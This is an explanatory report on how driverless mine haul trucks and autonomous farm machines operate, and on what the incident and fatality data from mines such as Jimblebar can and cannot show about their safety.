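# What driverless mines and farms show about deploying autonomous systems elsewhere

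## How do driverless machines work on a mine or a farm?

Driverless mining and farm machines are vehicles that drive and do work, such as carrying ore or pulling a planter, with nobody on board. The most established kind is the autonomous haul truck, which carries rock from the digging face of an open-pit mine to a crusher or a waste dump. One common model carries 290 tonnes, according to its Japanese manufacturer, Komatsu (2026). The trucks are part of an autonomous haulage system and are of little use without the rest of it, which consists of the software, radio network, digital map and control room that direct them.

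Engineers began developing driverless mining trucks in the mid-1990s, and the first commercial fleets started work in Chile and Australia in 2008, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by the US workplace-safety research agency NIOSH. Underground mines automated slightly earlier. By 2006 De Beers was running automated trucks and partly automated loaders at its Finch diamond mine in South Africa. Automated drills and bulldozers followed, and in 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto ran a driverless ore train 280 km from mine to port. Companies wanted both to save money and to improve safety. A driverless truck needs no breaks or shift changes, and there is nobody in the cab to get hurt. Mining companies report a good safety record, which advocates of autonomous systems elsewhere often cite.

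A mine is a controlled site, where one operator decides who and what may enter and how they move. A fenced field can be one too. Almost every step in how driverless machines work depends in some way on that control.

### One truck, one load

After a truck empties its tray, a central computer reads its position, selects a route and directs it to a particular shovel, according to *Self-Driving Mining Trucks*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The truck follows lanes on a digital map of the mine, which staff must update as digging moves the roads. Satellite positioning locates the truck on the map, while radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect nearby objects. The trade outlet Mining Technology reports that cabless trucks at the Yimin coal mine in China gather map data as they drive and update the map within minutes.

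The system keeps trucks apart by reserving each stretch of road for one truck at a time, a method that mining took from the railways. *Autonomous Haulage System for Mining Rationalization* gives the fullest account. Its authors, Hamada and Saito, were engineers at the manufacturer Hitachi Construction Machinery, then testing a prototype at an Australian coal mine with three real trucks and a number of simulated ones. The control system divides each route into sections and allows only one truck into each. As a truck nears the end of its section, it requests the next one and carries on if that section is free. The stretch reserved for a truck is called its permission line. If trucks A and B are approaching a point where two roads merge, and A already holds the merging section, B is refused permission and waits.

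Burns and Parfenov (2004), in *Permission system for controlling interaction between autonomous vehicles in mining operation*, patented a similar scheme that divides a mine into "permission zones". Hitachi's engineers chose the method largely to save radio capacity. Tracking every truck's position in real time fills the network with messages, whereas a truck that holds a section can drive through it without contacting the control system. Hamada and Saito estimate that their method supports about 1.7 times as many vehicles on the same network.

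A person takes part again at the digging face, because nobody has yet automated the excavator in production. In Hitachi's system, the excavator's operator marks where the next truck should stand, the software generates a route to that spot, and the truck backs in. The last few metres of the route change unusually often and can switch from one side of the excavator to the other between loads. Once full, the truck drives to the dump point, reserving its path as it goes. Hitachi's test site had three kinds of dump point, where trucks tipped their loads over an edge, in heaps on flat ground, or into a crusher. After tipping, the truck starts the cycle again.

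An object in the lane, an order from the control system or a lost radio link can stop the truck. The truck brakes for any object its sensors detect in the lane. Pascoe and colleagues studied BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia and found that the trucks there could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle, according to a summary by Haight and Burgess-Limerick. Their records ran from 2014 to 2018, and sensors have improved since. When the network failed at Jimblebar, trucks stopped immediately. A truck on Hitachi's system can finish the section it already has permission for, but it cannot get permission for the next one until the link returns.

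The designers want each of these stops to leave the machine in a safe state, usually standing still, which it can enter when something goes wrong without causing new danger. A truck parked on a dry haul road, with its stretch of road still closed to other trucks, is a fair example. The Western Australia Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), uses a slightly broader definition that also covers machines still running, and advises that a system should shut down to a safe condition if any part of it fails.

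Stopping does not always make a truck safe, though. A truck that has braked because a vehicle came too close enters what operators call exception mode, and it can drive off again once the vehicle's signal disappears. Anyone climbing aboard must first make sure the truck is in a different mode, "suspended". Lights on the outside show which mode it is in. Hard braking on a wet ramp can also make a truck slide out of its lane. Accidents have happened both when trucks drove off again and when they slid.

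### The people around the trucks

People still drive many of the vehicles in an open pit with driverless trucks. Hamada and Saito assumed 2.5 staffed vehicles for every dump truck when calculating how many vehicles their network could support. Graders smooth the roads, water carts wet them, bulldozers clear spilled rock from around the excavator, and light vehicles carry the other workers. The industry calls it mixed operation when autonomous and staffed machines work in the same area at the same time.

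The system cannot reserve road for a grader as it does for a truck, because nobody knows in advance exactly where the grader will go. Instead, a staffed, site-aware vehicle such as a grader broadcasts its position to the haulage system and has a screen that shows its driver the trucks' planned paths. In Hitachi's version, the software also projects a buffer area in front of the staffed vehicle. If the buffer overlaps a section of road reserved for a driverless truck, the driver gets a warning and the control system orders the truck to slow down or stop.

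A vehicle without this equipment may enter only behind an escort that has it. Drivers of staffed vehicles can also close a working area to the driverless trucks. At Jimblebar, the driver of a light vehicle could do this by pressing a button, but had to remember to press it.

Control-room staff watch the whole fleet. One controller whom Pascoe interviewed described looking after 25 trucks on average, alongside one "builder", who does the planning and layout work in the software. Controllers close roads, set speed limits, answer requests from people who want to enter the area, and deal with trucks that have stopped. The workload is heavy, and an experienced trainer told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that burnout among controllers is common. Field staff recover stranded trucks, calibrate and refuel them, and tell the control room about things that no sensor reports, usually rain. A human driver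 slows down on a wet ramp without being told and warns the other drivers by radio, but the driverless trucks at Jimblebar kept to the set speed until somebody noticed the water and put a slower zone on the map.

No single person has all the information. The controller has the map and the positions but cannot see the road surface, while the water-cart driver can see the surface but doesn't have the map or the positions. Some companies have moved the control room to a city far from the mine, which makes it easier to find staff, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick think it makes this problem worse.

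Driverless trucks change who is in danger as well as how much danger there is. Exposure is the time people spend where a machine could hurt them. A truck driver who moves to a control room goes from a full shift of exposure to none. The water-cart driver still has hours of exposure every day, now among trucks with no driver to make eye contact with.

### Underground: close the tunnel

Most driverless loaders in underground metal mines work under a much simpler rule that nobody else may be in the area. These loaders, called load-haul-dump units, are low vehicles that scoop up broken ore, carry it along a tunnel and tip it out. More than 50 mines have installed partly automated versions since 2006. An operator in a control room uses cameras to fill the bucket by remote control, then switches the loader to autonomous mode for the drive to the dump and back. At the Northparkes mine in Australia,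 one person could run four loaders, but crews found that too tiring and settled on three.

Mines usually keep pedestrians and other equipment out of the zone where these loaders run. This is strict segregation, in which barriers, locked zones or rules separate people and staffed vehicles from autonomous machines. The Finch mine did this in 2006 with an access-control system around the production area. Besides improving safety, segregation lets loaders keep working through blasting and shift changes, but it can disrupt other work. When Northparkes prepared to automate, staff worked out that closing sections of the mine would affect nearly every other underground job, because people could no longer pass through.

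Surface mines also segregate autonomous machines from people, but less completely. The Western Australia Department of Mines and Petroleum advises separating the autonomous fleet from staffed operations "where possible" and considering separate roads for light vehicles. Segregation is probably less complete in a pit because people in vehicles must constantly repair its wide roads, whereas a mine can shut the few entrances to a tunnel.

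Most earlier installations at surface mines kept staffed haul trucks apart from driverless ones, but more recent installations mix them. A manager at one mine with 82 trucks to convert said its haul routes were too complicated to run two separate fleets, so the system treats the staffed trucks as if they were autonomous.

### Tractors and field robots

A driverless tractor has far less machinery around it. It steers by satellite, usually with a correction signal from a ground station that reduces the error to a few centimetres. The farmer first records the field's boundary, for instance by driving round the edge once, and marks fixed obstacles such as ponds and power poles. The software then plans parallel passes across the field and the turns at each end. Cameras, radar or lidar watch for anything that is not on the map. If something appears, the tractor stops and sends an alert to a phone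 or tablet, often with a picture, and the farmer decides whether the tractor should carry on. Smaller, lighter field robots, which weed or sow at little more than walking pace, work in much the same way.

A farm usually has no control room and no permission line, since the tractor may be the only vehicle in the field. The supervisor may be doing another job a mile away. A person generally drives the tractor between fields because the route runs along a public road.

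Like a mine's closed zone, the tractor's boundary keeps the machine in, but it is a line in software and does nothing to keep people out. Some fields have a fence and a gate, while others have a hedge with gaps or a public footpath across the middle, and a child or a neighbour's dog carries no transmitter. On a mine, a truck's obstacle sensors back up a reservation system, radio positions and entry rules, but in an open field the sensors may be a visitor's only protection.

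People's exposure to the machines can be very low. Large fields have nobody in them most of the time, and a farmer who supervises from the house isn't exposed until the planter jams and somebody has to walk out and clear it.

### The conditions a machine is built for

The operational design domain is the set of conditions (place, speed, weather, traffic) in which an autonomous system is designed to work. The idea comes from road vehicles, and the usual definition, in the SAE J3016 standard for driving automation, refers to "operating conditions" without specifying them.

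Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, offers a tidier version. Describe the surroundings by a list of attributes, each with its possible values. All the combinations together make up the operational domain, which is roughly the world as the vehicle could meet it. The operational design domain is the subset of those combinations in which engineers designed the vehicle to operate safely. A short list of statements can mark out that subset, and Shakeri's example has three:

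- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

Each of the statements that define a vehicle's domain is either true or false at a given time and place. If any is false, the vehicle is outside its domain and should hand over to a driver or stop.

For a haul truck, the list might require a surveyed lane, no unescorted vehicle without site-awareness equipment, a working network and a road with enough grip. For a tractor, it might require a position inside the recorded boundary, a good satellite signal and air clear enough for the cameras. A mine operator can meet these requirements by regrading the ramp or turning a visitor back at the gate, while a carmaker mostly has to accept existing road conditions. The mine operator also has to check some of the requirements for the truck, as the wet roads at Jimblebar show.

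Some sites cannot meet the conditions at a reasonable cost. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited an underground mine built around a spiral ramp with tight turns. Human drivers forced their loaders round the corners, sometimes scraping the walls. The automated loaders stopped whenever they came too close to a wall, and the mine abandoned the automation project.

### How many there are

Most counts of driverless haul trucks come from trade analysts, and they have gone out of date quickly. Mining Technology reported 769 trucks worldwide in May 2021 and 1,068 a year later, including 706 in Australia and only 69 in China. Haight and Burgess-Limerick give a 2022 total of 1,070. Both sources forecast more than 1,800 trucks worldwide by the end of 2025.

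That forecast proved far too low. GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector 2025 Industry Research* (2025) gives a total of 3,832 trucks for July 2025. The best current count, from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), is 5,684 for July 2026. Both totals include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have a driver, so the number running without one is lower by an unknown amount.

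Nearly all of the recent growth has been in China. China's count rose from 562 in July 2024 to 2,090 a year later, when Australia, in second place, had 1,024, according to Mining Technology. By July 2026 China had 3,843. Outside China, the total grew only from 1,742 to 1,841 in the year to July 2026. The manufacturers' own figures fit that 1,841 fairly well. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck in April 2026, and Caterpillar, its American rival, had 827 working at the end of 2025, according to InvestMETS's *Caterpillar powers on* (2026). So if "ready" trucks are inflating the world total, the excess is probably mainly in China.

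Fleets vary in size. Mining Technology reports that the Baishihu coal mine in China has 420 autonomous haul trucks. Roy Hill, a large Australian iron-ore mine, has moved more than 500 million tonnes with 78 trucks converted to run autonomously, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

Where the trucks operate affects how well anyone can judge their safety. About two-thirds of them are now in China, but when Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally for detailed descriptions of incidents with automated mining equipment, only Australian authorities had any to offer.

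## How safe have driverless mine trucks been?

In three published comparisons, driverless haul trucks had better safety records than staffed ones, though the margins varied widely. A study of one Australian mine found 11% fewer incidents per hour of driving, the mining company BHP reports 75% fewer collisions, and figures from its rival Rio Tinto show 90% fewer near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

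Part of the spread comes from differences in what people counted. An incident rate is the number of recorded incidents divided by hours worked or distance driven, so it depends on which incidents staff choose to record as well as how many occur.

Driverless trucks have almost certainly reduced injuries, mainly because nobody is in the cab to be hurt. They have probably reduced collisions too, though outsiders can't tell by how much. Deaths are rare even with staffed trucks, so the lack of any known death involving driverless trucks so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

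### Counting incidents at Jimblebar

The most detailed comparison is *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), published in the World Safety Organization's *World Safety Journal*. It uses records from the 2014 to 2018 financial years at BHP's Jimblebar mine, which started up in 2013 and switched from staffed to driverless trucks during the period studied. Research of this kind is scarce. The first evaluation of driverless truck incidents at a mine was Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), which came twelve years after the first commercial fleets.

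The mine's database did not sort incidents into useful types, so the researcher read 1,223 incident reports and coded each by hand for whether it involved a truck, whether a person or the system was in control, what happened, and the underlying hazard. That left 998 truck incidents, 566 with staffed trucks and 432 with driverless ones. Staffed trucks had 968 incidents per million hours driven, and driverless trucks had 866.

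Chance could account for a gap of that size. If incidents are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.79 to 1.01, which just includes 1, meaning no difference.

A less careful search would have made the driverless trucks look much safer. Pascoe knew of some truck incidents that did not turn up in the database, because the search covered only health and safety. Mine staff had filed a significant portion of the driverless incidents under "financial" impact instead. When a truck with an empty cab slides into a bank of earth, the obvious loss is money, but the same slide with a driver aboard would probably have been filed as a safety incident. The article doesn't say how many incidents staff had filed this way. Safety statistics compiled from such a database in the usual way will miss them, and company figures rarely include enough detail to show whether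 that has happened.

### The 91% fall

The article's most quoted result is a 91% fall in the incident rate for the whole site, staffed and driverless trucks together, between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. Haight and Burgess-Limerick repeat it, and *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a white paper from the University of Queensland, cites it as an example of lower collision risk. The total includes strained backs and loads tipped at a red light, so it would be a poor measure of collisions even if the arithmetic were sound.

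The article gives an average of 921 incidents per million hours for the whole period, but the yearly rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51. An average can't be higher than every yearly rate, however the years are weighted, so the two sets of figures must be based on different hours or different incidents. Calculating from the separate rates for staffed and driverless trucks gives about 1.08 million truck hours in total, but 998 incidents at no more than 858 per million hours would require at least 1.16 million.

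The last year's rate of 51 looks the most doubtful. Pascoe and colleagues say driverless incidents increased while staffed ones declined. If the driverless count rose every year, at least a fifth of the 432 incidents, or 87, happened in the last year. A rate of 51 would then require 1.7 million truck hours that year, which is more than the other rates imply for all five years combined.

It is probably also more than the trucks could have driven. BHP had 300 driverless trucks in 2022, according to the trade magazine MINE, and 171 of those were at three other mines. The remaining 129, running nonstop, would drive 1.1 million hours in a year.

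The 91% figure for Jimblebar isn't reliable, because the calculation may have used the wrong hours or the final year's incident data may be incomplete. The rate may well have fallen steeply, since an operation with almost no driver injuries replaced a staffed one with many.

### What happens when the categories change

The comparison of 968 with 866 doesn't have this problem, since the totals and the hours agree, but the two totals consist of different things.

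The largest category for staffed trucks is driver injuries, with 136 cases, mostly to backs, shoulders and necks. The largest for driverless trucks is lane breaches, with 190 cases in which a truck drifted outside its assigned path, followed by 135 "proximity detections", in which the system detected a possible collision with another machine. Driver injuries can't happen in an empty cab. Human drivers have no assigned path, so straying a little out of lane on a wide haul road isn't recorded as a breach.

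Leaving out driver injuries lowers the incident rate for staffed trucks from 968 to about 735, which makes the driverless rate of 866 18% higher. Leaving out lane breaches and proximity detections instead lowers the driverless rate to about 214, 78% below the staffed rate of 968. With all three categories left out, the driverless rate is 71% lower.

None of these versions is conclusive. Driver injuries are real harm, and preventing them is one of the main reasons to automate, so it would be odd to ignore them when judging whether a mine has become safer. But a measure of how well the machine drives has to exclude them, because a driverless truck would prevent them even if it drove as badly as a person.

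Lane breaches are harder to interpret because they ranged from harmless drifts to slides by trucks weighing hundreds of tonnes, which could have killed someone coming the other way. The database recorded the severity of each incident, but the article doesn't break down its results by severity, so nobody outside the mine can tell how many of the breaches were dangerous.

Narrower categories are more informative. The table gives incidents per million truck hours, calculated from the counts that Pascoe and colleagues published. The last row groups incidents by cause and overlaps with the other rows.

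| Kind of incident | Staffed, count | Staffed, rate | Driverless, count | Driverless, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded incidents | 566 | 968 | 432 | 866 |
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 | 233 | 3 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 231 | 33 | 66 |
| Failure to give way to another haul truck | 74 | 127 | 0 | 0 |
| Any incident put down to road conditions | 32 | 55 | 116 | 233 |

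The fall in injuries is by far the most convincing result. It is too large to be chance, and differences in recording are unlikely to explain much of it, since people tend to notice when a colleague gets hurt. Most of it came from better working conditions rather than better driving. Drivers had been hurt by sitting for long periods, travelling over rough roads and being jolted when an excavator dropped rock into the truck's tray.

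Incident counts probably understate this benefit. They include a sudden back injury but not years of exposure to vibration, noise and dust, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick list among the hazards that automation removes.

The drop to zero in failures to give way is also convincing, because each driverless truck has its stretch of road reserved and does not have to judge who has priority. Staffed trucks failed to give way 74 times, usually because the driver was unsure who had priority, had not seen the other truck or forgot. The reservation system still depends on a good map and on trucks staying in their lanes.

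Reported contacts with other machines fell by 71% per hour, but some of that drop may reflect less reporting rather than fewer collisions. Many of these contacts were excavators hitting the truck's tray during loading. A driver feels such a blow and has every reason to report it. When the cab is empty, the contact is recorded only if the excavator's operator reports it or somebody later notices the dent.

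Road conditions is the only row in which the driverless trucks did worse than staffed ones, by a factor of about four. Recording again differs, because the system logs lane breaches that a driver might ignore. Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider it unknown whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than staffed ones, though it is plausible because the trucks cannot detect wet roads. The Jimblebar figures are consistent with more frequent traction loss but don't prove it.

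The study covers one mine with one product, the coding involved interpretation, and staff may not have reported every incident. Pascoe and his co-authors acknowledge these limits and advise treating the rates as an indicator rather than an absolute measure of reliability. Pascoe works in the Western Australian mining industry and has helped to deploy an autonomous haulage system, so he has inside knowledge and possibly a stake in the technology. Any resulting bias is hard to see in the results, since he sought out the incidents filed as "financial" and the article criticises the popular idea that automation eliminates the risk.

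### The companies' own comparisons

BHP says that driverless trucks at Jimblebar have had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without them. AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* reports that BHP responded by speeding up plans to automate nearly all of its heavy vehicles. BHP's statement doesn't include counts, hours or a definition of "collision incident". The 75% figure is close to the 71% fall in machine contacts in the table, but this is weak confirmation because both figures depend on incident reporting at the same mine.

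Pascoe and colleagues compared staffed and driverless trucks at one site, while BHP compared one site, Jimblebar, with others. Jimblebar was a new mine, and its roads may have been wider, better surfaced or less crowded than those at BHP's older pits. Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that research on driverless trucks treats well-designed and well-maintained haul roads as a key safety requirement. A company that automates a mine therefore has a strong reason to improve its roads, and better roads would also prevent collisions between staffed trucks.

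Comparing trucks within one mine avoids that difficulty, but changes at the mine over time can skew the comparison. Most of the staffed driving at Jimblebar came early, when the mine was new and people were still learning its layout, and most of the driverless driving came later. Safety would probably have improved somewhat even without driverless trucks.

Safety was also improving elsewhere at BHP, which reported a 65% fall in events with the potential to kill across its whole Western Australian iron-ore division between the 2018 and 2022 financial years. The company gave part of the credit to technology and automation, including driverless trucks and an anti-collision programme for mobile equipment. Anyone comparing Jimblebar with mines that had neither would attribute some of the anti-collision programme's effect to driverless trucks.

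Rio Tinto's comparison shows the widest gap. Its sites with driverless trucks had about 0.27 collision near misses involving trucks per million truck hours, against 2.76 at its staffed sites. About half of its surface mines use driverless haulage, and most of those are in Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who published the figures, caution that Rio Tinto's Australian mines may differ from its mines elsewhere in ways unrelated to automation. Regulation, training, road standards and staff's willingness to report near misses could all vary by country.

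The driverless figure must be based on very few near misses. MINE counted 187 driverless trucks at Rio Tinto in 2022. Even running nonstop, they would have logged only 1.6 million hours in a year, and at 0.27 near misses per million hours, they would have had about one every two years. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, because if the driverless rate came from a single near miss, the staffed rate would have produced about ten over the same number of hours.

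A more serious worry is that sites may count near misses differently. Jimblebar's driverless trucks had 135 proximity detections in about half a million hours, or roughly 270 per million. That is a thousand times Rio Tinto's near-miss rate, but it doesn't show that Rio Tinto's trucks are a thousand times safer. Rio Tinto presumably counts only the closest calls, whereas the Jimblebar figure includes cases where the system predicted that two paths might cross. The tenfold gap between Rio Tinto's two kinds of site is useful evidence about safety if the company applied its narrow definition the same way at both, but much weaker evidence if staff at one kind judge what counts as "close" by eye and staff at the other read it off a log.

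The same problem affects official figures. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found only 53 driverless truck incidents in the Western Australian regulator's public database, which covered every mine in the state for more than eleven years, while Pascoe and colleagues found 432 at a single mine in five years. Regulators ask mines to report only the more serious events. Some of the 53 incidents had little to do with automation, including a lightning strike that damaged a moving truck and could have killed a driver if one had been aboard.

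Reporting biases can make driverless trucks look either safer or more dangerous than they are. A company that has spent heavily on the trucks has reasons to present them well, and damage can be counted only as a financial loss if nobody was nearby. But the trucks record their own faults, and engineers study a new system's mistakes more closely than common driver errors, such as clipping a road divider.

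People at the mines hold a more uniform view. At every mine Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited, whatever the equipment, staff reported that automation had improved safety and health. Many had a stake in the automation's success, but they also worked near the machines or were responsible for people who did.

A stronger comparison would follow several mines that switched to driverless trucks at different times, using those that had not yet switched as controls. It would count the same kinds of events by the same rules before and after each switch, and report the number of events and truck hours as well as the rates. BHP and Rio Tinto probably hold enough data for such a study. For now, the evidence supports a substantial, perhaps large, reduction in collisions per truck hour, but it doesn't justify settling on 75% or 90% as the size of that reduction.

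### Zero injuries and the rule of three

Advocates often claim that driverless trucks have hurt nobody. OpenAutonomy's *When Robots Collide* (2025), an article on an industry website, reports no lost-time injuries attributed to autonomous vehicles across millions of operating hours. It credits Caterpillar with 90 million miles of driverless haulage without such an injury.

A lost-time injury is one that keeps a worker off the job, so a record of zero lost-time injuries doesn't rule out other injuries. At Jimblebar, three people were hurt while working on driverless trucks. One injured a shoulder lifting a refuelling hose, one was hurt when a truck's brakes engaged suddenly during a test, and one reached into a spinning lidar unit that appeared to be still. The article gives no information on whether any of them missed work. The record also covers only injuries "attributed" to the trucks,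 so somebody has to decide whether a truck caused an injury or was merely present.

Suppose the claim is true. A standard piece of statistics, the rule of three, shows how much a clean record can prove. Let each unit of exposure, such as a mile or an hour, carry a small probability p of an injury. If the units are independent, the probability of getting through N of them without any injury is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

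The chance of a clean record, e^(−pN), falls as p rises. It reaches 5% when pN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after N units without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate p is 3/N.

For Caterpillar's 90 million miles without a lost-time injury, the upper bound is one such injury per 30 million miles. The Jimblebar figures are per hour, so comparing the two requires an assumption about speed. Trucks at Jimblebar normally travelled at up to about 60 km/h. If Caterpillar's trucks never went faster than that, they needed at least 2.4 million hours to cover the distance, so the bound is at most about 1.25 lost-time injuries per million truck hours. Staffed trucks at Jimblebar had 233 driver injuries of all kinds per million hours. If at least 1% of those injuries kept the driver off work, the staffed trucks' lost-time injury rate was higher than the upper bound for Caterpillar's trucks.

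If the company counted properly, its record of zero injuries is some evidence that driverless trucks have reduced injuries. Injuries to truck drivers are common, so a long run without any would be very unlikely if nothing had changed. Deaths are much rarer, so a run without any is weaker evidence.

### What zero deaths can prove

Five fatal haul-truck incidents occurred in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012, according to a regulator's count that Pascoe and colleagues cite. That is about 0.38 a year over thirteen calendar years, a reasonable base rate for staffed haulage because driverless trucks were only starting to arrive then.

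Now imagine that half the state's haul trucks had run without drivers for ten years and had been exactly as deadly as staffed ones. The expected number of fatal incidents involving them would be

(5/13) × ½ × 10 ≈ 1.9,

and the probability of seeing none at all would be e^(−1.9), or about 15%. Ten years without a death would be mildly encouraging, but a fleet with no safety advantage whatever would manage it about one time in seven.

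The example assumes that fatal incidents are independent and equally likely in any year, that the fleet stays the same size, and that half the trucks carry half the risk. It also takes the base rate as known, but five events are far too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% confidence interval around five events runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the probability of ten years without a fatal incident could be anywhere from 54% down to 1%.

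If half the fleet were driverless, the rule of three implies that it would take nearly 16 years without a death to conclude at the 95% level that driverless trucks were any less deadly than staffed ones. Showing that they were at least twice as safe would take 31 years.

The worldwide driverless fleet is now much larger than in this example, so evidence builds up faster. The trade counts suggest very roughly 7,000 truck-years of driverless haulage outside China between mid-2021 and mid-2026. If nobody died, the upper bound on the rate is about 4 fatal incidents per 10,000 truck-years. Whether that is lower than the rate for staffed trucks depends on how many trucks Western Australia had when its five fatal incidents happened, which the regulator's count doesn't include. If the fleet averaged 500 trucks, the staffed rate would have been 7.7 per 10,000 truck-years, and the driverless record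 would be clearly better. If it averaged 1,000, the staffed rate would have been 3.8, and the driverless record would not yet show a difference.

Pooling the hours has another weakness because it assumes that each hour is an independent trial. A fleet's trucks share software, so an upgrade can introduce the same new error into all of them at once. Hours driven on an old version are also only partial evidence about the new one.

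### Who dies in haul-truck accidents

Recent notices from mine regulators give a better reason to think that driverless trucks save lives. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* describes a driver in Western Australia who lost control of a loaded truck on a long downhill ramp in August 2018 and died when it hit a bank of earth. In the United States, a driver died when a truck went through the barrier at the edge of a haul road and overturned into water in the pit, according to *August 25, 2025 Fatality* (2025), a notice from the federal mine-safety regulator, MSHA. MSHA's *September 8, 2025 Fatality* (2025) describes the death of a driver who was tipping a load on a stockpile when the ground gave way. On July 6, 2026, another American driver died when two haul trucks collided, according to MSHA's *Fatality Alert* (2026). It was the sixteenth death at a US mine that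 year and the fourth in the "powered haulage" category.

Later that month, a haul truck with a driver aboard and a light vehicle collided before dawn on a haul road at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. The light vehicle's passenger died and its driver went to hospital, while the truck's driver was unhurt, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026).

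In four of these five accidents, the person who died was driving a haul truck. With nobody in the trucks, the same crashes would have wrecked machinery but killed no one. These few recent cases aren't a proper sample, but they suggest that automation could prevent a large share of haul-truck deaths even if the trucks crashed just as often.

It also makes the absence of deaths weaker evidence of how well the trucks drive. A driverless truck can still kill people around it, as the staffed truck at Peak Downs did. Suppose only one in five fatal haul-truck incidents kills someone outside the trucks. In the Western Australian example, driverless trucks that were as dangerous to other people as staffed ones would then have a 68% chance of going ten years without killing anyone.

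### Has a driverless haul truck killed anyone?

As of December 2026, searches in English, Spanish and Chinese have found no case of an autonomous haul truck killing a person. Such a death could still have happened without turning up in these searches, and how likely that is depends on the country.

A death in Australia would be hard to miss, because Queensland's regulator issued its alert about Peak Downs on the day of the accident, and Western Australia's regulator publishes reports even on events in which nobody got hurt. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes one such event, in which two workers were boarding driverless trucks that had lost their network connection when the trucks drove forward. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe no deaths among the 53 truck incidents in the Western Australian database, which runs to May 2021. So there have probably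 been no deaths in Australia, but some incidents came close to causing one.

American data add very little because the United States had hardly any driverless trucks. In 2022, only about 85 of the world's total were outside Australia, Canada, China and Chile. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 injuries and near misses reported at US mines from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment. Seventy-six cases mentioned automation, but they involved things like automatic doors and conveyors, or turned out to be unrelated to it.

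The largest gap in the evidence is China, which has about two-thirds of the trucks. The searches did not cover the records of its mine-safety regulator. The comparisons from BHP, Rio Tinto and Jimblebar all predate most of the growth in China's fleet and come from companies with long experience of the technology. China's trucks probably now run more hours each year than all the others combined, so a first death could easily have happened there without becoming known abroad.

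## What is known about the safety of driverless farm machines?

Researchers know far less about the safety of driverless farm machines than about the safety of driverless mine trucks. The mining comparisons have flaws, but they include data on incidents and hours. The farm-policy outlet Agri-Pulse reported in late 2025 that a California state committee had spent about a year studying autonomous tractors and found almost no hard data on injuries involving them, in the state or abroad.

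Driverless farm machines probably prevent some injuries because, like driverless trucks, they require much less climbing on and off. Such climbing accounts for at least half of all accidents with manually driven farm machinery, according to *Driverless* (2025), a position paper by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and technical standards.

Much less is known about how well the machines avoid hitting people. So far they seem to have worked mostly with a supervisor close by or in fields with nobody else in them, and neither arrangement tests that ability much.

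### Why injuries are hard to count

In 2020, US agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting had 21.5 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, about six times the average for private industry, according to the review *Occupational Safety and Health with Technological Developments in Livestock Farms*. Farm injuries are common, but it is difficult to find out which ones involved a driverless machine.

In October 2023, American statisticians revised the standard codes they use to classify workplace injuries. Shutske, a farm-safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the California committee in *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* that data systems had only recently changed to pick up incidents with farm robots and autonomous machines. An injury caused by a driverless tractor in 2020 would probably have been recorded as an ordinary tractor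 accident.

The national census of fatal injuries also often lacks detail about the machine involved, according to Sullivan, Aby and Weichelt, who tested whether AgInjuryNews, a collection of media and public reports, could be used instead. News outlets would very likely report a death under a driverless tractor, but probably not a broken wrist or a near miss.

Many farm injuries never reach the official figures because farms with only a few employees are often exempt from reporting, as the agricultural engineer Salah Issa explains in AgWeb's *How Can Agricultural-Related Work Injuries Help Inform Safety Measures in the Future?*. The national count for 2020 was 18,750 injuries and illnesses serious enough to keep a farm worker off the job, which excludes farms with fewer than 11 workers. At Jimblebar, one researcher could search a single database covering a whole fleet, whereas the same number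 of machine hours on farms would involve hundreds of owners, few of whom employ anyone to write incident reports.

Even a complete list of injuries wouldn't give an injury rate, because nobody knows how many hours the machines run. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the agricultural commissioner's office in Mendocino County, a wine-growing area in California, doesn't register, inspect or count the machines, and the commissioner could identify only one deployment with confidence.

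Safety researchers at a 2022 workshop wanted a system that tracks exposure as well as injuries. *Occupational Safety Research Needs in the Field of Robotics and Autonomous Machines* (2025) lists the obstacles they described, including a lack of funding, long timelines and companies' concerns about intellectual property. Manufacturers may well have more data than they have published, since other US states let them run the same tractors more freely than California does.

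### What the research covers

Most academic work on the subject is about sensors. *Safety of Automated Agricultural Machineries* (Aby and Issa, 2023) reviewed more than 60 papers and sorted them into three topics: how machines perceive their surroundings, how engineers assess and reduce risk, and how people and machines interact. Most of the papers were about the first. Researchers had tried cameras, lidar, radar, ultrasound and thermal imaging, and got the best results by combining several.

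Most of this work dealt with detecting obstacles and overlooked what the machine should do next. In the University of Illinois' *Automated agricultural machinery requires new approaches to ensuring safety*, Issa gives the example of a sensor that has to be sensitive enough to stop the machine for a person, but may then also stop it for a squirrel or a bird. If the farmer is elsewhere, somebody may have to come back and reset the machine. This is partly a safety problem, because a farmer who has to keep resetting the machine has a good reason to turn the sensitivity down.

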